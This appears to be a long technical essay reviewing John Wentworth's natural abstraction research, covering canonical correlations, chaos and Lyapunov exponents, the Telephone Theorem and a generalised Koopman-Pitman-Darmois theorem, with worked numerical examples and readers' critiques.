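Low numerical rank is common and doesn't always have an interesting explanation. *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (2017) gives the example of film ratings, whose low rank researchers often attribute to a few meaningful genres. Its main theorem shows that low rank can persist "even without an underlying physical reason", and it describes families of data sets whose numerical rank grows only slowly as researchers add rows and columns. A low count therefore needs a comparison with other kinds of network, and Wentworth's runs on Erdős-Rényi graphs provide a first one.

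### Large covariance, little information

A channel with weak covariance may still carry a lot of information, because covariance depends on scale. In the earlier example of three variables feeding a single relay, the one nonzero singular value is 15 no matter how noisy the relay is. Suppose the extra noise in each of the two distant variables has variance 1. Those variables then carry about 1.13 nats of information about the three starting variables if the relay's noise also has variance 1, but about 0.004 nats if the relay's noise has variance 1,000 (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

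Canonical correlation analysis removes the effect of scale. It finds the weighted sum of the variables in X and the weighted sum of those in Y that have the highest possible correlation. It then finds the next-best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The correlations it finds, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, are the singular values of

Cov[X, X]^(−1/2) Cov[X, Y] Cov[Y, Y]^(−1/2)

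and they determine the mutual information between two jointly Gaussian groups:

I = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²)

The formula follows because invertible linear maps leave mutual information unchanged, a fact that *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors* (2021) also uses. We can therefore replace X and Y with their canonical variables, each of which has variance 1 and correlates only with its partner on the other side. The entropy of a group of jointly Gaussian variables is half the log determinant of its covariance matrix, plus a constant. For a pair of canonical variables with correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², so the pair shares −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats, and the pairs' contributions add up.

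Scientists already use this method to find short summaries. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) uses the formula to study how much the light from giant molecular clouds reveals about conditions inside them. *A guide to choosing data compression methods for cosmological inference* (2026) shows that compressing data by canonical correlation preserves as much mutual information as possible when both the data and the quantities to be estimated are Gaussian.

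Two channels with made-up numbers show how far covariance and information can diverge:

| | Variance at each end | Correlation | Covariance | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 10⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁵ | 0.005 |
| Channel B | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.96 |

An SVD of the covariance ranks A first, with a singular value about 100,000 times as large as B's, although B carries about 390 times as much information. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would still include both. But if A's variance were 10¹⁰, its covariance would be 10⁹ and B's singular value would fall below the tolerance. Only A would then be counted, and the summary would omit 99.7 per cent of the information.

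Long distances can produce the same mismatch without any contrived choice of units. Suppose two separate chains of nodes each begin with a variable of variance 1, and each later node adds noise of variance 1. Every weight is 2 in the first chain and 1.5 in the second. After 100 steps, the covariance between the start and the end is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ in the first chain and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ in the second. The ratio is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ discards the second chain. But each chain amplifies its early noise along with the signal, so the correlation between start and end levels off at 0.87 in the first chain and 0.75 in the second. The second chain therefore carries 0.41 of the 1.10 nats of mutual information, more than a third.

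Wentworth didn't publish canonical correlations, so it is unknown whether this happened in his network. Both methods give the same exact number of channels, because multiplying by invertible matrices doesn't change the rank. The number of channels that matter in practice could be anything up to that rank, which may be around 20, and could be fewer than three if some of the large singular values belong to noisy channels like A.

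Scale also makes the matching singular vectors harder to interpret. If one pattern dominates the variance inside neighbourhood 1, it will tend to dominate the covariance with every distant neighbourhood it reaches at all. The first singular vectors would then agree almost regardless of how much information reaches those neighbourhoods. Comparing the canonical variables would test more strictly whether distant neighbourhoods share a summary.

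The formula can fail when the variables are not Gaussian. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* includes an example in which the correlation is zero while the true mutual information tends to infinity. Canonical correlations therefore suit the linear network much better than a system with strongly nonlinear dynamics.

### Was the network at a critical point?

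Whether the result carries over to other weights depends on Wentworth's claim that a weight variance of 2/3 put the network at the boundary between fading and growing signals. By the earlier rough estimate, the average variance about doubles at each step, so with noise of variance 1 it would rise from 1 to 2,047 in ten steps.

Growth in a typical network is slower than the average. Its rate depends on the average logarithm of the growth, which is easy to bound for an idealised mesh of columns in which each node feeds exactly three nodes in the next. The effect of a single noise term can be measured by summing its squared size over each column. If the whole effect is at one node, the next column's total is the old total times the sum of three squared weights. The logarithm of that sum averages about 0.32, which corresponds to growth of 38 per cent per step. If the effect is spread over several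 nodes, large and small weights partly even out and growth is faster, though it can't exceed doubling per step.

The same calculation for other weights puts the boundary at a variance between 1/3 and 0.48. Wentworth's variance of 2/3 is above that range, so the idealised network would be in the growing regime. Irregularities in a real mesh could move the boundary up. For instance, a noise effect at a node with only two children typically shrinks by about a quarter at the next step.

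The published values fit a growing network reasonably well. If the noise had variance 1, the largest singular value for pair 1–3 would correspond to roughly 33 to 70 steps of growth at these rates, and the mesh is wide enough for that. In pair 1–2, the first singular value is about 4,900 times the second, which looks rather like the single giant component that Wentworth expected from large weights and considered boring. The case for criticality is weak, and it was the main support for the claim that the network should abstract well at all other weights.

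The same growth appears in simulations used to study causal discovery, the problem of recovering a network's arrows from data. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found that variance tends to rise along the arrows because each node accumulates contributions from all its ancestors. They introduced varsortability, the fraction of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance node to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulated linear networks. Their weights were between 0.5 and 2 in size, and two-thirds exceeded 1. Only about 22 per cent of Wentworth's would, so the 0.94 figure doesn't apply directly to his networks.

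The effect can decide the outcome of an experiment. In a test on simulated time series, *Composable Causality* (2026) compared a dedicated algorithm with a simple method that sorts variables by variance and then fits regressions. The algorithm scored 0.99 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, and the simple method scored 0.93. On data rescaled to give every variable the same variance, the algorithm scored 0.82 and the simple method 0.81, barely better than the 0.79 the simple method got with a random order.

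Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) point out in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* that rescaling the finished data leaves some trace of the growth. Further downstream, each node's own noise is a smaller share of its variance, so nodes become almost exact functions of their parents. In the chain with weight 2, the correlation between neighbouring nodes is 0.89 at the first link, 0.98 at the second and 0.99 at the third, and rescaling doesn't change these numbers. They instead rescale each variable as soon as the simulation generates it, before its children use it, which gives every link in the chain a correlation of 0.89. In a version of Wentworth's mesh built this way, noise would have the same chance of wiping out information everywhere.

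### What a repeat should report

No published replication of the experiment has turned up. A repeat could resolve most of the uncertainty if it reported the following:

- The canonical correlations for each pair of neighbourhoods, along with the number of channels needed to hold, say, 99 per cent of the mutual information. Unlike a cut-off at 10⁻⁸ of the largest covariance, this threshold doesn't depend on scale.
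- The same networks at ordinary and much higher precision. Inverting the covariance matrix of a neighbourhood loses many digits when some patterns vary billions of times more than others. A safer method is to take the rows of total effects for each neighbourhood, convert each set to perpendicular rows of length 1, and compute the singular values of the product of the two sets.
- The placement of the points, the direction of the edges and the exact rank. A standard network-flow algorithm can find the smallest separating sets, which would replace the estimate of about 20 with a definite number for each pair.
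- Results from several hundred random networks, including the failures, to show how often the summary is short and how often distant neighbourhoods agree on it.
- A range of weight variances on both sides of the supposed boundary, with the varsortability of each network, plus a version that rescales every variable during generation.
- Several distances between the same two sizes of neighbourhood. *Gaussian Natural Latents*, a LessWrong post that uses canonical correlations to study approximate summaries, predicts that shared concepts lose their components one at a time as distance grows, instead of blurring gradually. A plot of canonical correlations against distance would show which channels disappear first and how far the last ones reach.

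## Extending the calculation to chaotic systems

In the linear network, matrix algebra gives the exact answer. Wentworth spent the six months after April 2021 trying to do the same calculation in more realistic simulations. He planned to approximate complicated systems with linear pieces, but in his September update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* he reported that this had failed, because the pieces leave out what makes a system chaotic.

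He needed an approximation because, outside the linear case, exact computation requires summing over all the noise between two regions, which takes too long, and the answer takes up too much space.

### Summing over the noise

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked in a comment on the September update which problem was so hard. Wentworth answered that it was calculating the distribution of some variables in a Bayes net given some others, with no restriction on the net or the choice of variables. This problem is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in the class #P. Those problems involve counting solutions, such as the combinations of true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, whereas problems in the class NP involve deciding only whether a solution exists.

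Calculating a probability in a Bayes net can involve counting. Suppose a small net has three fair coins, A, B and C, as its noise variables, and a fourth node that equals 1 when the formula "(A or B) and (B or C)" is true. Five of the eight combinations of coins satisfy the formula, so the node equals 1 with probability 5/8. Anyone who can calculate that probability can multiply it by eight to get the number of solutions. With 300 coins there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and nobody knows a fast method that counts the solutions of every such formula.

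The calculation is easier when variables interact only with their neighbours, but in a large mesh it is still impractical. A program can work through a chain one variable at a time using a small table, whereas in a mesh it has to keep track of a whole cross-section at once. Wentworth's mesh was a couple of hundred nodes across, so even with two states per node, the table would have about 2²⁰⁰ entries, or 10⁶⁰.

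However, #P-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case. In *Computing Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth notes that the problem may still be manageable in most practical cases, though only with heuristics and approximations. Random sampling is the simplest of these. If a program flips all 300 coins 10,000 times and records how often the formula is true, the result will usually be within 0.01 of the true probability. This accuracy does not depend on the number of coins.

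Wentworth needed to know how Y behaves when X is in one particular state, and sampling works less well for that. If X consists of 100 fair coins, any given state comes up about once in 10³⁰ samples. When X is a complete snapshot of an earlier moment, the program can instead set X to the desired state and run the simulation forward. It can't do this when X and Y are regions that lie side by side and share causes in their past.

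### Storing the answer

Wentworth illustrates the storage problem with a wooden chair. Suppose one chunk of the chair consists of 100 small patches of wood, each with 10 possible states. A table giving the probability of every combination has 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. That table applies to only one state of the distant chunk. If the distant chunk also has 100 such patches, a complete answer needs 10¹⁰⁰ tables.

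The linear-Gaussian case avoids this problem because a few numbers determine the whole distribution. For two groups of 100 variables, predicting one group from the other takes 10,000 weights, and describing the remaining spread takes at most another 10,000 numbers. *Gaussian Natural Latents* calls this setting "the easy toy case", and a realistic simulation may not have such a compact description.

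Studying only small systems would avoid both problems, but Wentworth rejected this because abstraction matters mainly in large ones. The human brain gave him some encouragement. It handles concepts such as chairs without exponentially large storage, so a compact way to represent them presumably exists.

### Approximating with linear pieces

A smooth curve looks straight under enough magnification, and the same is true of a smooth simulation with many variables. Near any given state, the Jacobian (the table of slopes from inputs to outputs) describes the next step almost perfectly. If J₁, J₂ and so on are the Jacobians along a trajectory, a small disturbance d₀ at the start becomes

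dₙ ≈ Jₙ · … · J₂ · J₁ · d₀

after n steps. This is a linear system, so it has covariances and singular values just like those in the April experiment.

A commenter on *Computing Natural Abstractions* had independently thought of a similar method for inspecting neural networks, whose neurons respond almost linearly to small enough changes in an input. The reply was that the method could not always work, because it tackles the #P-hard part of the problem directly, but would solve many problems if it worked well in practice.

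Wentworth hoped to use something like a Lyapunov exponent to work out which information survives. A Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate, so a tiny gap between them grows roughly in proportion to e^(λt). For a map of a single variable, λ is the average logarithm of the absolute value of the map's slope.

The growth in uncertainty can vary a lot from step to step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives an example in which uncertainty grows by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. The total is a factor of 32, which averages out to a doubling per step, even though the uncertainty shrank at the third step. The logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos, multiplies a small uncertainty by its slope, which is 3.2 at x = 0.1 but only 0.4 at x = 0.45. Over a long run, the average growth is again a doubling per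 step.

Wentworth expected that he could calculate such rates locally and deduce the abstractions of at least some chaotic systems from them. Experiments on those systems would then suggest how to handle harder ones.

### Two maps with the same slope

The plan fails even with a single variable. Two rules for updating a number x that starts between 0 and 1 illustrate this. The first doubles x. The second doubles x and keeps only the part after the decimal point, written 2x mod 1. Both maps have slope 2, except at the second map's jump at x = 0.5, so both have a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, about 0.69 per step. In both, an initial uncertainty of 0.001 grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten steps, to about 1.

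| Start | After ten steps of x → 2x | After ten steps of x → 2x mod 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 307.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3005 | 307.712 | 0.712 |
| 0.301 | 308.224 | 0.224 |
| 0.8 | 819.2 | 0.2 |

Plain doubling increases the range of possible values by the same factor as the uncertainty, so the final values are as easy to tell apart as the starting values were. After ten doublings, someone who measures the final value with an error of 1 can divide by 1,024 and recover the starting value to about 0.001.

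Under doubling mod 1, every value stays between 0 and 1, so an error of 1 covers the whole range and makes the measurement useless. Even a perfect measurement would leave 1,024 possible starting points, spread evenly across the interval. Starting points 0.3 and 0.8 give the same values from the first doubling on, while 0.3 and 0.3005 end up far apart.

Writing x in binary makes the loss easy to see. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and "mod 1" deletes the digit that crosses the binary point. After ten steps, the ten digits that gave the starting value to within 0.001 are gone, and only unmeasured digits remain.

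The linear method can't detect this difference. If the starting value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the correlation between the starting and final values after ten steps is 1 for plain doubling and 1/1,024 for doubling mod 1. A calculation based on the slope gives a correlation of 1 for both and overestimates the covariance for doubling mod 1 by a factor of about a million.

A calculation based only on Jacobians can also miscount the variables in a summary. Suppose each system has a second variable that never changes, like the energy of a gas. The summary needs both variables under plain doubling, but only the constant one under doubling mod 1. The Jacobians are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on them can get both counts right.

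Growth therefore protects a signal in a linear network by making it large compared with any later noise, but growth in a chaotic system moves unknown small-scale detail up to the scale at which people measure.

In the September update, Wentworth illustrates the problem with a trajectory that leaves a small box, makes a large loop and returns almost to where it began. Inside the box, the trajectories look like a bundle of nearly straight lines. Because the loop is outside, nobody can tell from the box alone whether the system is chaotic or which information it will erase. The box shows how fast neighbouring trajectories separate within it, but that wasn't enough for his purpose.

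A system can keep returning near its starting point without losing information about where it started. For example, a point that moves a fixed distance around a circle at each step can come back near its start forever, and its original position stays easy to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes chaos to a combination of stretching and folding. Stretching separates neighbouring trajectories, and folding keeps them within a limited region, where trajectories from different places come close together. The encyclopedia gives x → 1.1x, starting from 0.5, as an example of unstable motion that isn't chaotic because it never comes back.

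The plan would also have failed with an exact, global Lyapunov exponent, because the two doubling maps have the same exponent. The same encyclopedia entry lists several counterexamples to the popular definition of chaos as a positive global exponent, including systems whose trajectories go to infinity.

### Could more pieces solve the problem?

The obvious fix is to divide the system's possible states into many small boxes and record how trajectories move between them, but this replaces the sum over noise with a sum over routes, which can also become unmanageable. For doubling mod 1, two boxes are enough, one for each half of the interval. Each half stretches over the whole interval in one step, so the number of possible routes doubles every step and reaches 1,024 after ten. A system with 100 variables, each split into only two pieces, needs 2¹⁰⁰ boxes before any routes are counted.

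Another option is to follow a whole probability distribution instead of a single trajectory. Wentworth suggested this in 2023 when he listed the limits of his test on two particle clusters. He expected that test to fail in chaotic systems because their derivatives typically diverge. Differentiating one distribution with respect to another would be more useful, but he considered this far harder to compute.

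Doubling mod 1 shows why distributions would work better. Suppose the starting values lean slightly towards the upper end of the interval, with probability density 1 + a(x − ½) for some small number a. After one step the density is 1 + (a/2)(x − ½), and after ten the tilt has fallen to a/1,024. The shrinking tilt correctly shows that the information is disappearing, whereas a small change in the starting position doubles at each step. But storing the distribution on a grid has the same problem as the table for the chair, because 100 variables with ten cells for each require 10¹⁰⁰ cells.

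A reader of the original project proposal ran into exploding derivatives. Wentworth had suggested simulating flexible objects, computing the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the initial state, and checking whether its singular vectors picked out the objects a person would recognise. He recommended cloth, jelly or waves, with enough damping to prevent small-scale chaos.

The reader built a simpler version from particles joined by springs, starting with five particles and 200 steps. A faster version handled hundreds of particles over more than 1,000 steps, but the derivatives exploded even in a run that looked stable, in which wheels made of particles bounced off each other. The reader suspected that the residual motion of individual particles, unlike that of the wheels as a whole, was extremely sensitive to the starting conditions. Wentworth also thought microscopic chaos was more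 likely than large-scale chaos. This is weak evidence, because the reader still wanted to check the program for mistakes. If the suspicion is right, the failure is serious, because the largest singular values would describe the jitter of particles instead of the positions of the wheels.

### Why not leave chaos out?

Chaos was central to Wentworth's explanation of why short summaries should exist. In an essay written before the project proposal, he worked out how fast errors grow along a row of billiard balls of radius R, spaced a distance L apart. Each collision multiplies an error in direction by about L/(2R), which is ten for balls 6 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres apart. After five collisions, an aiming error of a hundred-thousandth of a radian grows to about a radian, which is too large to allow any prediction.

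The laws of motion for frictionless balls are reversible, so no information is destroyed. It becomes mixed with digits that nobody knows. Wentworth compares this to learning that two hidden coins landed the same way up, which gives one bit about the pair but none about either coin alone. The energy does not mix with the unknown digits, so it remains useful for prediction.

On this account, chaos is why only conserved quantities survive over long times. A method limited to systems without chaos would have excluded the gas, Wentworth's clearest example of a natural abstraction. In his 2023 post, Wentworth still thought chaos was probably responsible for much of the real world's abstractability.

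The essay doesn't show how short the summaries are. Wentworth noted that a summary that drops only ten million variables out of 6 × 10²³ would be of little use. He considered their size an empirical question, so he needed a calculation that worked in chaotic systems.

Information can also be lost without chaos. Suppose balls circle a ring without colliding, and an observer knows each ball's speed to within 0.001 laps per second. After 1,000 seconds a ball could be anywhere on the ring, but its speed is as well known as before. The uncertainty in position grows linearly instead of exponentially, so the Lyapunov exponents are zero, but only the speed, which is conserved, remains useful. Wentworth's essay also mentions that ordinary uncertainty about the environment can hide information without chaos.

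### Suggestions from readers

In a comment on the September update, David Reber said he thought Wentworth had gone too quickly from one extreme to the other. The April network was linear and had no cycles, whereas chaos, he argued, requires feedback between variables. He suggested linear systems with cycles as an intermediate step, and pointed out that many useful systems are not chaotic. A commenter on *Computing Natural Abstractions* had already proposed studying networks whose structure repeats over time or space.

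Reber's claim that a network without cycles can't be chaotic holds only if each variable appears once. If every moment has its own copy of each variable, feedback becomes a chain of arrows from earlier copies to later ones. Ten steps of doubling mod 1, a chaotic map, form such a chain without cycles. The April network couldn't be chaotic because it was linear.

His middle step would have taken little work to try. The equation x = Wx + e still has the solution x = (I − W)⁻¹e when the graph has cycles, as long as the inverse exists. For instance, if two nodes feed each other with weight 0.5, one unit of noise at either node changes that node by 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33 units. The same covariance calculation would apply to thermostats, vibrating structures and other systems with feedback.

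Adding feedback to a linear system wouldn't have led to chaos, because patterns in a linear system grow, shrink or oscillate at fixed rates and never fold back. Wentworth doesn't appear to have tried such experiments, though they could have shown how feedback affects the length of a summary and would have kept the practical work going while he looked for a better theory.

Adam Shai, another commenter, pointed to the physicist Jim Crutchfield's work on chaotic systems, which groups past histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. This grouping closely resembles Wentworth's definition of a summary. For doubling mod 1, suppose an observer records only whether x is in the lower or upper half of the interval at each step. If the starting point is random, the record looks exactly like a series of fair coin flips. All pasts then give the same predictions, so they form a single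 group and the summary is correctly empty. The method succeeds because it uses whole trajectories instead of slopes. With many variables, however, the number of possible records grows exponentially, and finding the groups takes as much computation as the original problem.

One reader suggested reducing the computation needed for the integrals by turning the problem into a logical formula and using a program to estimate its number of solutions. Such programs add random conditions, each removing about half the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to count. If nine solutions remain after 40 conditions, the original formula had roughly 9 × 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹³. These programs can handle many formulas that are far too large for exact counting, so the suggestion was reasonable for systems whose variables take only a few values. Continuous variables would first have to be converted to binary,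 and a chaotic simulation needs many digits because the least significant ones soon affect the result.

Even a perfect counter would return only one probability at a time. Finding a summary means comparing the predictions for every state of X, and 100 two-state variables have about 10³⁰ states. Approximate counting could therefore help to check a proposed summary, but researchers would still need another way to find one. After giving up on linear pieces, Wentworth paused his experiments and turned to statistical mechanics, where physicists already describe chaotic gases with a few conserved quantities.

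## Searching for conserved quantities instead of computing integrals

Wentworth tried to extend two tools from statistical mechanics, conserved quantities and exponential families, from gases to Bayes nets in general. Physicists use exponential families to model whatever the conserved quantities leave random. In such a family, the log probability of a state is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a base term and a normalising constant. For an ordinary gas, the feature is energy, and its weight depends on the temperature.

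In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth reported the Telephone Theorem, which concerns conserved quantities, and his generalisation of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which concerns exponential families. He hoped that together they would make summaries practical to compute.

### The Telephone Theorem

The Telephone Theorem is named after the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line of players. Wentworth published it in *Information At A Distance Is Mediated By Deterministic Constraints* (2021). He considers a sequence of nested Markov blankets, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each of which separates all the earlier ones from the rest of the system. Information from M₁ can reach M₃ only through M₂, so the blankets form a chain. They could be successive layers of air around a hot toaster, or snapshots of all the molecules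 in a box of gas at successive moments.

According to the theorem, there is a function fₙ for each blanket such that fₙ(Mₙ) keeps everything Mₙ reveals about M₁, and such that, far along the chain,

fₙ(Mₙ) ≈ fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

with an error that shrinks towards zero. Wentworth calls an equation of this kind a deterministic constraint. The functions can differ from one blanket to the next. The air is cooler further from the toaster, for instance, but the difference is predictable, so each fₙ can correct for it.

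The proof starts from the fact that the mutual information I(M₁; Mₙ) can only stay the same or fall along the chain, because each blanket learns about M₁ only from the one before. It can't fall below zero. If it is finite to begin with, it must therefore approach a limit, and the loss at each step must shrink to nothing. In a chain, that loss is

I(M₁; Mₙ) − I(M₁; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₁; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The right-hand side is the information Mₙ adds about M₁ when Mₙ₊₁ is already known. Once it is close to zero, P(M₁ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) is close to P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁). But P(M₁ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) always equals P(M₁ | Mₙ), because Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₁ only through Mₙ. So P(M₁ | Mₙ) and P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁) are nearly equal. Defining fₙ(Mₙ) as the whole distribution P(M₁ | Mₙ) gives the constraint.

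Wentworth first proved the exact case, in which two neighbouring blankets contain the same information, but dropped it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. Two and a half months later, while looking at a drawing of nested blankets, he noticed that the mutual information has to level off, which leads to the same condition. His published appendix still covers only the exact case. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out a proof for the limit in March 2023, in a long review of Wentworth's theory. They showed that fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability, so the chance of a difference larger than any fixed margin goes to zero.

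The earlier coin-flip example with noisy relays illustrates the theorem. Let M₁ be two fair coin flips. At each step, the chain copies the first bit exactly and flips the second with probability 0.1.

| Steps | Chance that the second bit is wrong | Information left about the second bit | Information left about both bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.531 bits | 1.531 bits |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.320 bits | 1.320 bits |
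| 5 | 0.336 | 0.079 bits | 1.079 bits |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.008 bits | 1.008 bits |
| 20 | 0.494 | 0.0001 bits | 1.0001 bits |

Only the first bit survives in the long run, and it is the one that takes the same value in every blanket.

A commenter objected that information can cross a huge distance in a single hop, as when somebody sees a star. Someone pointed out in reply that the light still passes through many layers of nearly empty space. The trip only seems like one hop because each layer transmits the information almost perfectly.

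### Constraints that never hold exactly

In the September update, Wentworth claimed more in his summary of the theorem than he had proved. He wrote that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run, and that only quantities "exactly equal between two parts of the system" can conserve it. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the equality may fail at every finite step.

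The noisy bit shows this. If its copy is 1 after ten steps, the original was 1 with probability 0.554, and if the copy is 0, that probability is 0.446. After eleven steps, the two possible values are 0.543 and 0.457. So f₁₀(M₁₀) never equals f₁₁(M₁₁), and the same is true of every other pair of neighbours in the chain, even though the values all approach 0.5.

That information is eventually lost anyway. Cases where an inexact constraint carries information forever are more interesting, and Wentworth had described one in the original post, under the heading "The Big Loophole". Somebody cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece and throws the first away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on, so the number of strings doubles every round. Each cut adds an independent error with a standard deviation of, say, 1 millimetre.

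No string exactly matches its parent, but the errors partly cancel in the average length of a round. The average typically changes by about 0.02 millimetres between rounds 10 and 11, and by about 0.0007 millimetres between rounds 20 and 21. It stays within about 1 millimetre of the original length however long the process runs. If the original length came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the strings carry 3.83 bits of information about it after the first round and at least 3.32 bits after every later round. In a single chain, where each string is copied from the one before, only about 0.07 bits would remain after 1,000 copies.

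Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit is an average of this kind, over many independent errors. He listed this as an open question in September. It matters for any search because a program that looked only for exact equalities would not find the length of the string.

### Equations instead of integrals

Wentworth was excited about the theorem mainly because looking for constraints involves no high-dimensional integrals. A program has to find functions that agree across two neighbouring layers, which it can do by solving equations or minimising a mismatch. He called this "not exactly easy, in general", but much more tractable than integration. This approach would also solve the storage problem, since a pair of functions takes up little space.

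A collision between two balls shows how such a search could go. A ball of mass 1 moving at speed 4 hits a stationary ball of mass 3. It bounces back at speed 2, and the heavier ball moves off at speed 2. Suppose a program looks for a conserved combination of five features: the two velocities, their squares and their product. The first velocity changes by −6, the second by 2, their squares by −12 and 4, and the product by −4. If the program gives these features the weights a, b, c, d and e, conservation requires

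−6a + 2b − 12c + 4d − 4e = 0

One more collision at different speeds gives a second equation. The two equations together leave only momentum, its square, energy and combinations of these. The program doesn't need any information about the thousands of collisions that might follow. If the balls also bounce off the walls of a box, those bounces reverse velocities, which rules out momentum and leaves only energy.

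For linear functions, the search is the canonical correlation analysis described earlier. It compares a weighted sum of the variables in one layer with a weighted sum of those in another, each scaled to have variance 1. The average squared difference between the sums is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation, so two sums give an exact linear constraint when their correlation is 1. With 100 variables in each layer, a computer can find all such pairs almost instantly.

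The approach has some weaknesses that these small examples don't show. Finding energy was easy because the list of features included squared velocities, but in an unfamiliar system nobody knows which features to include. The search can also accept constraints that hold only approximately. If two neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.99, a search with a tolerance of one per cent will accept the pair as a constraint. But if every later step is equally noisy, the correlation falls to 0.37 after 100 steps and to about 0.00004 after 1,000. The length of the string survives because its constraint gets more accurate with every round, and a program would have to check for this improvement.

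Chan, Lang and Jenner raised the more basic difficulty that mutual information does not reflect how hard a message is to read. If one layer encrypts what it receives, all the information is still there and the theorem still guarantees a constraint, but finding the function requires breaking the encryption. Wentworth fully agreed that his results ignored how abstractions are represented, and said he had mainly been working on this for the past month.

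### How much survives?

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires the surviving information to be small, but the Telephone Theorem puts no limit on its size. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that the theorem also holds for a chain that loses nothing. If M₁ contains a million bits and every blanket copies all of them, the summary is also a million bits long.

Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries. On AXRP in 2022, he was more careful, saying that most information "presumably" isn't conserved well enough to travel far, which is an assumption about the physical world. When the review came out, he largely conceded the point. He wrote that he had got "a bit overexcited" and had for a while treated deterministic constraints as practically implying low dimension, because they tend to in physics. In hindsight he thought this was "arguably not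 true in general at all."

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the functions fₙ correspond to recognisable quantities such as temperature or length. In the proof, fₙ(Mₙ) is just the distribution P(M₁ | Mₙ). One reader's deliberately uncharitable summary was that half the theorem is true by definition and the other half just means that information can't keep being lost forever. The same reader noticed that the source M₁ stays fixed while the distant blanket varies. Showing that a summary of one object can be used to predict many different distant things requires a further argument.

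None of this refutes the theorem, which still helps anyone writing a search program by showing where to look for long-range information. It doesn't establish how much the search will find. The April experiment was at least an attempt to estimate that numerically.

Taking the limit of infinite distance is also a problem. A gear's rotation matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy, so a theorem about that limit would discard the rotation along with the vibrations of the gear's atoms. Wentworth agreed with this criticism.

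### When does a short summary force an exponential form?

During the months he had set the Telephone Theorem aside, Wentworth worked on the distribution of everything a summary leaves out. Even if a chunk of wood has a short summary, listing the probabilities of its microscopic states given that summary could still take an enormous table. An exponential family would replace the table with a few features and weights.

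The classical result dates from the 1930s and concerns sufficient statistics, which are summaries of data that keep everything relevant to an unknown parameter. Suppose somebody flips a coin 1,000 times to estimate its probability of heads, θ. If k flips come up heads, the log probability of the whole sequence is

k · ln(θ / (1 − θ)) + 1,000 · ln(1 − θ)

The data enter only through k, so this one number can replace all 1,000. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares are enough. Some other distributions can't be summarized this way. For example, estimating the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, without losing information requires keeping every measurement.

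The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem identifies the distributions that do allow it. If the measurements are independent and come from the same distribution, a summary of fixed size exists for any amount of data only if

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(w(Θ) · Σ g(Xᵢ)) · Π h(Xᵢ)

In this exponential form, g lists the features of a single measurement, w gives their weights, h is the base term, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

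Parts of a physical system are neither independent nor identically distributed, so Wentworth relaxed both conditions in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021). If the variables are independent but have different distributions, and a summary of D numbers exists, then at most D variables can lack the exponential form. In a Bayes net, a variable that lacks this form can also affect the terms for its neighbours, so exceptions occur in clusters. If each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions.

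The proof takes the logarithm of the ratio between the data's probability under each parameter value and its probability under one reference value. In a Bayes net the probability is a product of local terms, so the logarithm is a sum of local terms. If D numbers determine that sum, changing the data can move it in at most D independent directions. At most D variables are needed to supply those directions. The variables that don't interact with them can only move the sum within the same D-dimensional space, and their contributions reduce to D features added together. Wentworth worked out this step separately in *The Additive Summary Equation*.

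For circuits built from simple logic gates, he put k at 6. A summary of three numbers would then allow fewer than 108 exceptions. That is negligible among a million variables, but in a neighbourhood of 109 nodes, like the first one in the April experiment, the theorem would guarantee almost nothing. (That network was Gaussian, and so had the exponential form by construction.)

Readers pointed out conditions that the post had omitted or mentioned only briefly. One asked what "dimension" means, since any number of real numbers can be packed into one, for instance by interleaving their digits, so the theorem needs the summary to be reasonably smooth. A commenter on *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* noted that the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. If measurements are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum, the largest measurement is a complete summary, but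 these distributions don't form an exponential family.

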